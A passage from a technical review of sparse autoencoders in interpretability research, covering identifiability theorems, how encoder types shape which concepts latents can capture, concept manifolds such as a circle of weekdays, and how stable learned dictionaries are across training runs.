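(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where δ is less than 1. If this holds for codes with 2k active atoms, it applies to the difference between any two codes with k. Two codes that give nearly the same activation must then be nearly the same themselves. The property allows many more active atoms than coherence does. Shi and colleagues report that sparse optimisation can work in a layer whose width grows roughly in proportion to the number of active concepts, whereas a single linear map that works for every combination needs a width that grows nearly with its square. The drawback is that nobody can check the property directly, since there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms from 4,096.

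Barez and colleagues think that high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models. They describe work that fine-tunes a model together with an SAE while pushing the atoms towards right angles, which makes the codes unique. This may be a good way to build a more interpretable model, but it does not recover the original model's concepts, because fine-tuning changes the network.

### Learning the dictionary as well

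The classical recovery conditions assume a known dictionary, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating them as theorems about SAEs, which learn the dictionary and the encoder together. In the synthetic tests of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), an iterative algorithm given the true dictionary recovered the codes almost perfectly. The dictionary atoms learned by SAEs pointed in substantially wrong directions, and running the iterative algorithm on those atoms did not help.

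Some theorems do cover the dictionary. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that, if each input contains only a few concepts and some further conditions hold, the smallest set of concepts is identifiable even when their number is unknown. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compare the true dictionary with alternatives of other sizes. Suppose the true dictionary has M atoms, uses at most K of them for any input, and satisfies the lower half of the isometry condition. Then any alternative that satisfies the same condition and reproduces every activation exactly must use at least K atoms for some input, or at least 2K if it has fewer than M atoms in total.

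This is a strong result, but it does not rule out alternative sets of more than M atoms, and nobody knows M for a real network. It also requires the inputs to include every combination of K atoms, in varied amounts. With 4,096 atoms and K = 40, no data set could contain them all, and many combinations may be impossible, such as a text that is both entirely French and entirely German. Peng and colleagues say that the theorem does not prove such atoms exist, and that its conclusion is so strong that one might take it as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

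### When two SAEs must agree

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set a more modest target. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs, with unlimited data from the same source, are guaranteed to give nearly the same dictionary and codes, after reordering atoms and flipping signs. This definition does not require knowing the true concepts. Recovering them requires at least this consistency, since a method whose results change from run to run cannot be finding one true set each time. Consistency does not guarantee recovery, however, because a method could make the same mistake every time.

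They first prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. The proof constructs a dictionary in which two groups of atoms span the same plane. Ignoring their lengths, suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The activation (4, 5) equals 4 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) and also 1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (1, 2). Two encoders could therefore reconstruct it perfectly from the same dictionary with no active atoms in common. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, and the one in the proof is contrived, since all its atoms lie in a space of only k dimensions, where k is the number of active atoms.

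Nelson and colleagues' positive theorem relies on an approximate isometry condition. The ordinary version of this condition must hold for every possible combination of atoms, but theirs must hold only for combinations formed by pooling the active atoms of two inputs from the data. Both SAEs must also reconstruct activations accurately, and the coefficients must vary enough. For every atom, there must be two inputs whose active atoms have only that one in common, and no two atoms can always occur together. Under these conditions, the two dictionaries and their codes match to within a bounded error, which shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

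After the paper was accepted, they used an OpenAI model to help formalise the main argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. In the process, they found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak, and they fixed it.

The theorem requires a much lower reconstruction error than current SAEs achieve. For activations of length 1 and 40 active atoms, its conditions can hold only if the squared error stays below about 0.0002. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model had an average squared error of 0.148. The theorem therefore describes conditions that could make SAEs agree, but it doesn't guarantee that the ones in this study will.

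Their identifiable SAE, or iSAE, makes two changes to a TopK SAE. It allows negative coefficients (AbsTopK), so that one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite. It also adds a training penalty for departures from the approximate isometry condition. A further version, iSAE-ME, replaces the encoder's single pass with five refinement steps. The table shows the squared reconstruction error and the overlap between the active atoms of two training runs, where 1 means identical. The synthetic data is generated from random atoms, Pythia-160M is a small language model, and DINOv2 is an image network.

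| SAE | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: overlap | DINOv2: error | DINOv2: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.356 |

On synthetic data, iSAE-ME is almost perfectly stable, and most of the improvement comes from its better encoder. Applying a separate sparse coding algorithm to the dictionaries that AbsTopK had learned raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.914. Those dictionaries were already good, but AbsTopK's simple encoder could not find the right codes. The same algorithm did little for TopK, whose dictionaries were poor, which fits the result in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*.

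The pattern does not hold in real networks, where iSAE-ME has the lowest error and the worst overlap. On Pythia-160M, the isometry penalty reduced the overlap from 0.631 to 0.526, although it improved the property it was meant to improve. No version had both a lower error and a higher overlap than TopK on either network. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation causes most of the remaining trouble, but also mention that the SAEs may be too small. Another possibility is that real activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions, for instance because some concepts lie along curves.

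### Exact recovery and extreme sparsity

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask when a simple SAE returns exactly the right codes. Their SAE has no offsets, uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder, and minimises only the reconstruction error. They assume that overlapping concept directions point away from one another, in opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of superposition. Under these assumptions, the true directions form one of the best possible dictionaries, but the codes can still be wrong.

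In one example, three concepts have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third mostly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs the activation perfectly but gives the second concept a fifth of its true strength and misses the third.

They then prove that the codes become exact in the limit where each concept is almost always absent. An input then almost never contains two concepts at once, so nothing can cancel. This condition is very demanding. With 200 concepts, each absent 99 per cent of the time, an average input still contains two. Using an SAE with 40 active latents assumes that each input contains many concepts, which is far from this limit.

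Cui and colleagues conclude that full recovery is "mathematically impossible under realistic sparsity", but their proof covers only one simple type of SAE and one arrangement of directions. Under the isometry condition that Peng and colleagues use, sparse codes are unique without extreme sparsity. That condition excludes opposite pairs, such as (0, 1) and (0, −1), because they add up to zero. The two results are compatible because they assume different geometries. In the cancelling example, the activation does not contain enough information for any SAE to recover the strengths.

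### What an optimal dictionary looks like

The theorems above assume that the data consists of sparse combinations of true concepts. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, drops that assumption and works out what any dictionary must look like if it minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, with non-negative codes. The result applies to whatever data a network produces and does not depend on a particular encoder.

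The main condition applies to pairs of atoms. For each input where atom A is inactive, it uses the ratio of atom B's coefficient to that coefficient's average over the whole data set. At an optimum, 1 minus the cosine similarity of A and B must lie between the smallest and largest of these ratios. If B's coefficient varies widely while A is inactive, the range is wide, and the two atoms can have any angle between them.

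Concepts in a hierarchy fail this test. Let A be "dog" and B be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the value is always −1, and the cosine similarity has to be 1. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain separate atoms for the two unless they point in the same direction. As in the three-atom example, merging reduces the penalty. If "dog" and "labrador" are at right angles and equally strong, the penalty for each labrador is 2 with two atoms and 1.41 with one merged atom. The dictionary ends up with one atom for labradors and another for the remaining dogs, so the absence of a general "dog" atom is not evidence that the network lacks the concept.

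The same reasoning implies that widening the dictionary under this loss does not bring it closer to a fixed list of concepts. Whenever an activation uses two atoms, adding an atom in that activation's direction would lower the penalty. Dorrell shows that with enough atoms, this continues until each direction in which data occurs has its own atom.

The outcome may be different for SAEs that limit the number of active atoms without penalizing their coefficients. Peng and colleagues prove that, with a suitable limit, a large enough dictionary of this kind identifies when a parent concept and its children are active, although their exact directions remain ambiguous. So whether an SAE recovers a hierarchy depends on the loss and the sparsity setting as well as the network.

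### Which conditions can be checked

Researchers can check some of these conditions on a real network, but mostly for the extracted concepts rather than the true ones.

| Condition | What a researcher can check |
|---|---|
| Concepts are independent and not Gaussian | Only whether the extracted concepts are |
| The encoder is faithful | Possible with artificial images whose factors are known |
| Low mutual coherence | Easy for a learned dictionary; 4,096 atoms form about 8.4 million pairs |
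| Restricted isometry for all combinations | Not feasible |
| Approximate isometry | An average over sampled combinations, but not the worst case |
| Atoms occur in varied combinations | Yes, in the learned codes |
| Concepts are extremely sparse | Not for the true concepts; in a TopK SAE, the researcher sets the number of active latents |
| The pairwise condition for an optimal dictionary | Yes |

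Approximate isometry can fail even when the average deviation from it is small. Nelson and colleagues measure how far certain eigenvalues deviate from 1, and the condition fails if any one of them deviates by 1 or more. For the iSAE on Pythia-160M, the mean squared deviation was 0.114. Over 80 eigenvalues, the squared deviations sum to about 9, and a deviation of 1 would account for only 1 of that, so the average doesn't rule out a failure.

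Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE for the language model GPT-2 small and found no violations in 14 million pairs. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French or German Wikipedia, or computer code. The test helps detect when a dictionary no longer suits the data, but passing it is evidence only that the dictionary was optimised well, not that it contains the true concepts.

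A dictionary could pass every available check and still be wrong. The atoms in each of the rectangle network's two alternative dictionaries are at right angles to each other, so both dictionaries have zero coherence and satisfy the isometry condition perfectly.

Another approach is to test a theory's predictions. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the true atoms still recovers the most common ones if it is close to optimal and allows the right number of active atoms. An atom is guaranteed to be recovered if its frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit, though the theorem does not give the constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore retain many atoms from smaller ones, and in two text-embedding models about 70 per cent of the atoms in SAEs of size 4,096 had matches in every larger SAE. This supports the theory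 to some extent, because the prediction could have failed. But atoms that result from the method's biases could persist in the same way.

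## What each method assumes about the shape of concepts

An SAE's biases depend partly on its encoder, which determines the regions of activation space that can activate a latent. A latent can match a concept only if the concept occupies such a region. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these regions for the common types of SAE and concludes that each type can miss concepts that another would find.

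### From the encoder to the receptive field

The encoders compute a vector of scores, v = Wx + b, with one score for each latent. They then project v onto a permitted set S, which means replacing it with the closest vector in S.

- ReLU permits any list without negative entries, and the closest one is (3, 0, 2).
- TopK permits lists with no negative entries and at most K non-zero ones. With K = 1, the closest is (3, 0, 0).
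- JumpReLU adds up two projections. One is a ReLU shifted by each latent's threshold, and the other turns the scores into zeros and ones, which switch latents off or on. With thresholds of 2.5, the result is again (3, 0, 0).

Training an SAE therefore means solving a second optimisation problem, the projection, inside the usual one. The projection rules out every code the encoder cannot produce, even codes that would have a lower loss.

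Hindupur and colleagues borrow the term "receptive field" from neuroscience for the set of activations that make a latent active. A ReLU latent is active when its score, w · x + b, is positive, where w is its row of W. Its receptive field is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU can shift the boundary, but it stays flat. A TopK latent must also have one of the K highest scores to be active. Leaving offsets aside, doubling an activation doubles every score without changing their order, so the receptive field consists of wedges that spread out from a single point, and TopK can tell concepts apart by their angle but not by their length.

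For each latent to respond to a single concept, the data must fit these shapes. For ReLU and JumpReLU, a flat boundary must separate each concept from all the others. For TopK, the concepts must lie at different angles. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all vary in the same number of dimensions. If one concept varies in 2 dimensions and another in 50, no single K suits both.

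### An encoder based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) to avoid these assumptions. Each latent has a prototype, a learned point in activation space. The encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to every prototype, multiplies each squared distance by −λ, and projects the resulting list onto the set of non-negative lists whose entries add up to 1.

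With prototypes at (1, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2), the squared distances from an activation of (1.5, 0) are 0.25, 2.25 and 6.25. If λ = 0.25, the permitted list closest to the resulting scores is (0.75, 0.25, 0). If the atoms equal the prototypes, this reconstructs the activation exactly, since 0.75 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (3, 0) = (1.5, 0). An activation at (1, 0) would use only the first latent, so the number of active latents varies between inputs.

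In SpaDE, a latent's receptive field is a patch around its prototype, with edges that depend on the neighbouring prototypes. The method assumes that concepts lie some distance apart.

| SAE | Receptive field | What must separate concepts | Can concepts differ in dimension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Half-space | A flat boundary | Yes |
| TopK | Wedges from one point | Angle | No |
| SpaDE | Patch around a prototype | Distance | Yes |

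### Four experiments

Hindupur and colleagues first tested these predictions on six tight clusters in a plane, each standing for a concept. The clusters are 60 degrees apart, and their centres alternate between distance 1 and distance 3 from the origin. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the others. But the inner cluster at (1, 0) lies inside the triangle formed by the three outer clusters, so every half-plane that contains it also contains at least one outer cluster.

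A latent's F1 score combines precision (the share of the latent's activity that falls on the concept) with recall (the share of the concept for which the latent is active), and a perfect score is 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but at most 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both. The flat boundary explains much of ReLU's failure but not quite all of it, because a half-plane containing an inner cluster and just one outer cluster would have scored 0.67.

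The next experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had similar total variance but spread it over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other SAEs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters, and reached 80 per cent on nearly all of them across a range of settings.

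Hindupur and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, training a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial, English-like grammar and treating parts of speech as the concepts. TopK needed a different K for each part of speech to bring its error below 5 per cent. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower F1 scores than SpaDE, whose best latents scored 1, and their scores peaked at different sparsity levels for different parts of speech. If anything, the comparison favoured the older designs, because the researchers reported the best results from a sweep of settings for those but kept SpaDE's sparsity setting from the artificial clusters.

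Finally, Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs with 200 latents on DINOv2's activations for Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. SpaDE's latents matched the classes best, with an F1 of 1 for a few, such as tench and French horn. Scores for ReLU and JumpReLU varied between classes, which they take as a sign that some classes are harder to separate with a flat boundary. However, training may also have missed a flat boundary that exists. A linear probe for each class would help distinguish these explanations. The test also measures only agreement with the photographs' labels, which are human categories.

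Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is the best SAE for every purpose. They acknowledge that distance may not separate all concepts, that other properties of concepts may matter, and that SpaDE can split a concept into overly narrow cases. They also studied only mutually exclusive concepts, such as the classes of photographs.

This last restriction is serious because, under superposition, an activation is a sum of several concepts. Suppose an activation is the sum of one of 7 vectors for the day and one of 12 for the month. A dictionary of directions needs 19 atoms, one for each vector. SpaDE's prototypes lie among whole activations, so it needs 84 to cover every combination, and none represents Tuesday alone. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for concepts in perpendicular subspaces. In the paper's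 tests on activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE explained about 62 per cent of the variance, while five standard designs each explained at least 84 per cent.

### Days of the week on a circle

A concept that is a single direction can vary only in strength, but some concepts vary in other ways. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that these models use such circles for arithmetic with days. Researchers call curves and surfaces of this kind concept manifolds.

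Suppose the circle has radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day about 51 degrees further around, so Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97). A dictionary can represent the circle in two ways.

It can span the circle with two atoms, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Wednesday's code is (−0.22, 0.97), and the same two atoms can represent every other day. An ordinary SAE can't use negative coefficients, so without a suitable offset it needs at least three atoms, though all seven days can still share them.

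Alternatively, it can place seven atoms around the circle, one pointing at each day. Wednesday's code then has a single non-zero entry, a 1.

Both dictionaries reconstruct the days perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours tiling. With two atoms, the L1 penalty is 0.22 + 0.97 = 1.19 for Wednesday and averages 1.27 over the week. With seven atoms, the penalty is 1 for every day. Engels and colleagues argue that a large enough SAE is therefore likely to learn many atoms around a circle that is active often enough.

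Tiling hides how the days are related. On the circle, "three days later" is a rotation of 154 degrees, while in the tiled code it is a lookup table with seven entries, one for each day.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs only on points from a circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents all tiled the circle, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents. In a real network, those latents might be needed for rarer concepts. To study this, Michaud et al. assumed that the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n latents reduce the loss on a manifold to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts found by an SAE with N latents grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). In one simulation, a single very common manifold took up so many latents that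 an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million concepts.

Nobody knows α or β for a real network, though, and the result depends on the manifold's exact form. The SAEs did not tile the manifold when its points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, so the problem may not arise in practice.

### What SAEs do with manifolds in practice

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small group of atoms spans the manifold, and the same group is active everywhere on it. In shattering, each atom covers its own patch. In dilution, many overlapping atoms cover each patch, and no small group accounts for the whole.

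Suppose a manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace spanned by k atoms of an SAE's dictionary. In theory, an ideal sparse coding algorithm using that dictionary will capture the manifold if the SAE reconstructs it well and the dictionary's mutual coherence is below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k is 2, so the coherence must be below 1/3. The seven-atom dictionary for the days fails this condition because neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62.

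They then generated data from 48 known manifolds, such as circles, spheres and helices, with four present in each input. TopK SAEs came closest to capture when K was about 4. A smaller K led to shattering, and a larger K led to dilution.

In a language model they found mostly dilution. They trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and looked at concepts such as colour, temperature, year and day of the week. For each manifold, they selected the most useful atoms one by one and measured how much of the variation these atoms explained. This amount kept rising until the number of atoms was well above the manifold's dimension. In most SAEs, some latents were active for years with a particular last digit, while others carried information about the decade. For the days, latents were selective for individual days, and the boundaries between them were flat or wedge-shaped depending on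 the type of SAE, as Hindupur and colleagues would predict.

Another option is to build manifolds into the method. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups atoms into small blocks and penalises or limits the active blocks, but lets the coefficients within an active block take any sign. One block can then represent the whole circle of days. On artificial sums of known manifolds, the best-matching block reproduced 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in a manifold's contribution, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK SAE. However, the data came from the same model of activations that motivated the method. The method also assumes that each concept lies in a flat subspace with few dimensions, and the researcher must choose the block size.

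### Concepts as sets of data points

A more general approach is to define a concept by the points it covers, whatever their shape. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set of data points to which it applies. A group of latents also defines a set, consisting of the points for which all of them are active. Learning a concept means making the two sets agree, and there are three grades of agreement:

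- **Detection:** all the latents are active for every point in the concept, but they may be active for other points too.
- **Separation:** in addition, for every data point outside the concept, at least one of the latents is inactive.
- **Approximation:** the sets agree, up to a small error, across activation space, including regions where there is no data.

A latent that is active for all seven days detects Monday but does not separate it.

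Zhang and colleagues prove which concepts ReLU SAEs can separate. Their conditions use the convex hull of a set of points, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them. Ignoring some details about boundaries, one latent can separate a concept exactly when the concept's convex hull does not intersect the convex hull of everything else. Several latents together can separate a concept whenever its convex hull contains no points from outside the concept.

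On the circle, a single latent can separate the weekend from the weekdays. It cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because the convex hulls of the two sets overlap, but several latents together can. If the activation for "week" lay at the centre, no group of latents could be active for all seven days without also being active for "week". This limit comes partly from defining a group as active only when all its latents are. Seven latents that tile the circle work differently, because any one of them being active indicates a day.

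According to the theorems, no single ReLU latent can separate an inner cluster in the six-cluster experiment, but several together can. On similar data, Zhang and colleagues raised the F1 score for a surrounded cluster from 0.405 with one ReLU latent to 0.887 with seven, using the best of ten training runs. An SAE can therefore contain a concept that no single latent matches.

Approximation, the most demanding grade, matters for inputs unlike the training data. Adding ReLU latents can make the error arbitrarily small only if the concept is essentially convex. For a smooth convex concept in r dimensions, the guaranteed error with m latents shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/(r−1)). Halving this error takes twice as many latents in 3 dimensions and about a thousand times as many in 21.

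These results concern what an encoder could represent with ideal weights, and trained SAEs can fall well short of that. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues looked in 36 SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B for the most selective latent that was active for at least 70 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) beginning with that letter. The latent roughly matched the letter in only 5 per cent of cases. The latent for "b" was also active for "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to represent something more like "b near the start".

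Defining concepts as sets of data points makes such mismatches measurable. But it also treats two concepts as one if they apply to the same data points, even when the network computes them separately.

### How a mismatch can look like success

A method can score well even when its assumptions are wrong. In the six-cluster experiment, when many latents were active, three of the four SAEs had similar reconstruction errors, and TopK's was considerably lower. TopK had used two latents as axes for the whole plane, which reconstructs every point without identifying any cluster. Similarly, the standard SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B explained most of the variance but did not represent the manifolds compactly.

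Inspecting individual latents may not reveal a mismatch between an SAE's assumptions and the shape of a concept. If an SAE tiles the circle of days with seven latents, each can have an F1 of 1 for its own day, although none represents position in the week. The researcher finds concepts of the shape the encoder allows, and could easily take them as evidence that concepts have that shape. Hindupur and colleagues compare their argument to the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, since both imply that a method's assumptions must match the data. A mismatch can also look like instability if two training runs tile the same circle with different atoms.

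### Testing the shape first

Researchers could avoid some mismatches by measuring the shape of concepts before choosing a method. If a concept already has a name, they can do this without an SAE. Bhalla and colleagues wrote prompts that varied a single quantity, such as the temperature outside, and applied PCA to the activations. Temperatures lay along a line, days around a circle and years along a helix. Researchers can also count the dimensions needed to explain most of a concept's variance, or use a linear probe to check whether a flat boundary separates it from other concepts. These tests don't depend on the SAE being considered, so they aren't circular, but the shape they find may depend on the prompts.

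Unnamed concepts are harder to test. Engels and colleagues group SAE atoms that point in similar directions, reconstruct activations from one group at a time, and test whether the resulting cloud of points could be a combination of simpler concepts. One test rotates a two-dimensional cloud to find the pair of axes whose coordinates depend least on each other. If the coordinates are independent, the cloud may be just two independent concepts. The other test finds the narrow band that contains the largest share of the points. A large share suggests a mixture of concepts that do not occur together. By both measures, the circle of days was harder to separate into simpler concepts than typical groups were.

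This procedure is partly circular, because the SAE determines which clouds are tested. It can still produce evidence against the SAE's assumptions, as it did for the days, but it will miss a manifold if the atoms that represent it are not grouped together, which is a real risk. Bhalla and colleagues tried to group the latents for colours, days and temperature. Similarity of direction failed as a criterion, but joint activity worked much better. They also used joint activity to find a previously unidentified manifold for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

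Researchers can also compare how much information different methods need to describe the same activations. Fel and colleagues did this for the image network DINOv3 and found that blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, with concepts typically having two to four dimensions. This comparison does not start from any one method's output, but it can only rank the methods that researchers have tried, and the network may not use the shortest description.

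A sensible approach would be to measure the shapes of many named concepts, choose a method that suits them, and test it on other named concepts. This avoids circularity for named concepts, but applying the method to unnamed ones still requires assuming that they have similar shapes. Even named concepts vary a good deal in shape. In addition to lines, a circle and a helix, Bhalla and colleagues describe a paraboloid for colours and a tree for geography.

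## Whether retraining or resizing the dictionary changes the concepts

If an SAE's atoms are the network's own concepts, retraining the SAE from a different random seed should produce the same atoms. A bigger dictionary should add concepts that a smaller one had no room for, without changing the ones already there. Researchers have tried both retraining and resizing, and the dictionary changes in each case. How serious the change is depends partly on how researchers decide that two atoms are the same.

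### Pairing up atoms

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,041 in another. Researchers therefore start by pairing the atoms of the two dictionaries, usually by cosine similarity. Best-match pairing gives each atom in the first dictionary its closest atom in the second, even if several atoms end up with the same partner. One-to-one pairing allows each atom only one partner and picks the set of pairs with the highest total similarity.

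Suppose two dictionaries have two atoms each, with these cosine similarities:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Best-match pairing matches both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, for an average similarity of 0.85. One-to-one pairing can match a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, for a total of 1.2, or a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for a total of 1.4. It picks the second option because the total is higher, and the average is 0.7. Many studies count a pair as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7. By that rule, both a₁ and a₂ have a match under best-match pairing, but only a₂ does under one-to-one pairing.

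With real dictionaries, the choice of pairing procedure matters little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that 98 per cent of the latents matched by either procedure were matched by both. The choice of summary statistic matters more. If 70 per cent of atoms have a similarity of 0.95 to their partners and the rest have 0.35, the average similarity is 0.77 and 70 per cent of atoms count as matches. If every atom has a similarity of 0.69, the average is only a little lower, but none count as matches. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the average and the share of matches, along with a stricter count that also requires the encoder rows to match.

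These scores need a chance level for comparison. In 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a typical size of 1/√768, or 0.036. Among 16,384 random directions, the closest one to a given atom has a similarity of at most about 0.16 on average, far below a threshold of 0.7. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this with trained dictionaries by rotating one of them at random. The rotation preserves the angles between its own atoms but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary, and afterwards no pair reached 0.7. This control may set the chance level slightly too low. Activations favour some directions over others, so two unrelated dictionaries trained on them could look somewhat alike, and the rotation removes that resemblance too.

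Two atoms with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart, and only 49 per cent of one atom's squared length lies along the other. Lim and colleagues therefore also compared when the latents were active. For latents with a match in every other run, the median correlation between the activations of the two partners was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest atom. These figures suggest that atoms that pass the threshold respond to the same inputs.

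### Same data, different seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the initial weights, differed. Under their strict criterion, a latent counts as shared only if its atom and its encoder row both match it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of latents met this criterion. The similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of poor ones, so the result does not depend much on the exact threshold.

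The 30 per cent figure mentioned earlier comes from much larger SAEs, with 131,000 latents, for Llama 3 8B. Within Pythia-160M, agreement also fell with larger dictionaries and with more active latents per input, but rose with longer training.

The share of latents that appeared in only one SAE fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs it was still about 35 per cent, and a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the trend better than one that fell to zero.

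Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, including one that was active for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model could predict whether a text activated the latent with about 87 per cent accuracy, yet the latent's similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a single run misses some interpretable concepts that another run finds.

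Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between training runs to the loss, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves). Different starting points lead to different optima. TopK may make this worse because latents switch on and off abruptly. In their tests on GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did.

### A more optimistic result

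Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, report that SAEs can learn highly consistent features across training runs. When they paired features one-to-one between TopK SAEs trained on the same model, Pythia-160M, the average similarity was about 0.80.

Part of the gap is due to the measure. If 42 per cent of Paulo and Belrose's latents had matched at 0.95 and the rest at 0.4, the average would have been 0.63, still well short of 0.80. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents and compared only the atoms, not the encoder rows. They studied a different site, the residual stream, which is the running total that each layer of a language model adds to, and they chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Length of training cannot explain the gap, since Song and colleagues used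 500 million tokens and Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion. Dictionary size and the choice of settings are probably the main causes, but confirming this would take an experiment that varied these factors one at a time.

Similarity also varied widely with how often latents were active. Latents active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most active group. A dictionary can therefore have a high average similarity while its rarest concepts change from run to run.

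The two papers also disagree about architecture. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent of seven designs, and noted that many latents in their ReLU SAEs were rarely active and matched badly. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues used nearly the same measure on the image network DINOv2 and obtained 0.71 for ReLU and 0.54 for TopK. Neither ReLU nor TopK seems to be more stable in general.

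The number of active latents can matter even more than the design. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia-70m. When K, the number of active latents, was 64, 64 per cent of latents had a match in both of the other runs. This fell to 56 per cent at K = 128 and 3.4 per cent at K = 256. Most latents were never active at K = 256, but even among those that were, only about 16 per cent were stable. The sparsity limit is probably too loose to favour any one dictionary when 256 latents can be used to reconstruct 512 numbers.

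Most of these figures may be too high. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained all their SAEs on data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues suspect makes the runs easier to match.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Gerasimov and colleagues studied individual latents rather than whole dictionaries. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and K = 64. For each latent in one reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The fraction with a match estimates the probability that the latent reappears in another SAE. This averaged roughly 0.75, or about 71 of the 95 SAEs.

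A latent counts as stable here if its probability is at least 0.95, and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52 per cent of latents were stable and 10 per cent unstable. The table shows how this varied with the type of SAE.

| SAE | Active latents per input | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
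| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Here ReLU SAEs were by far the most stable, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training reduced the unstable share for TopK SAEs until it levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

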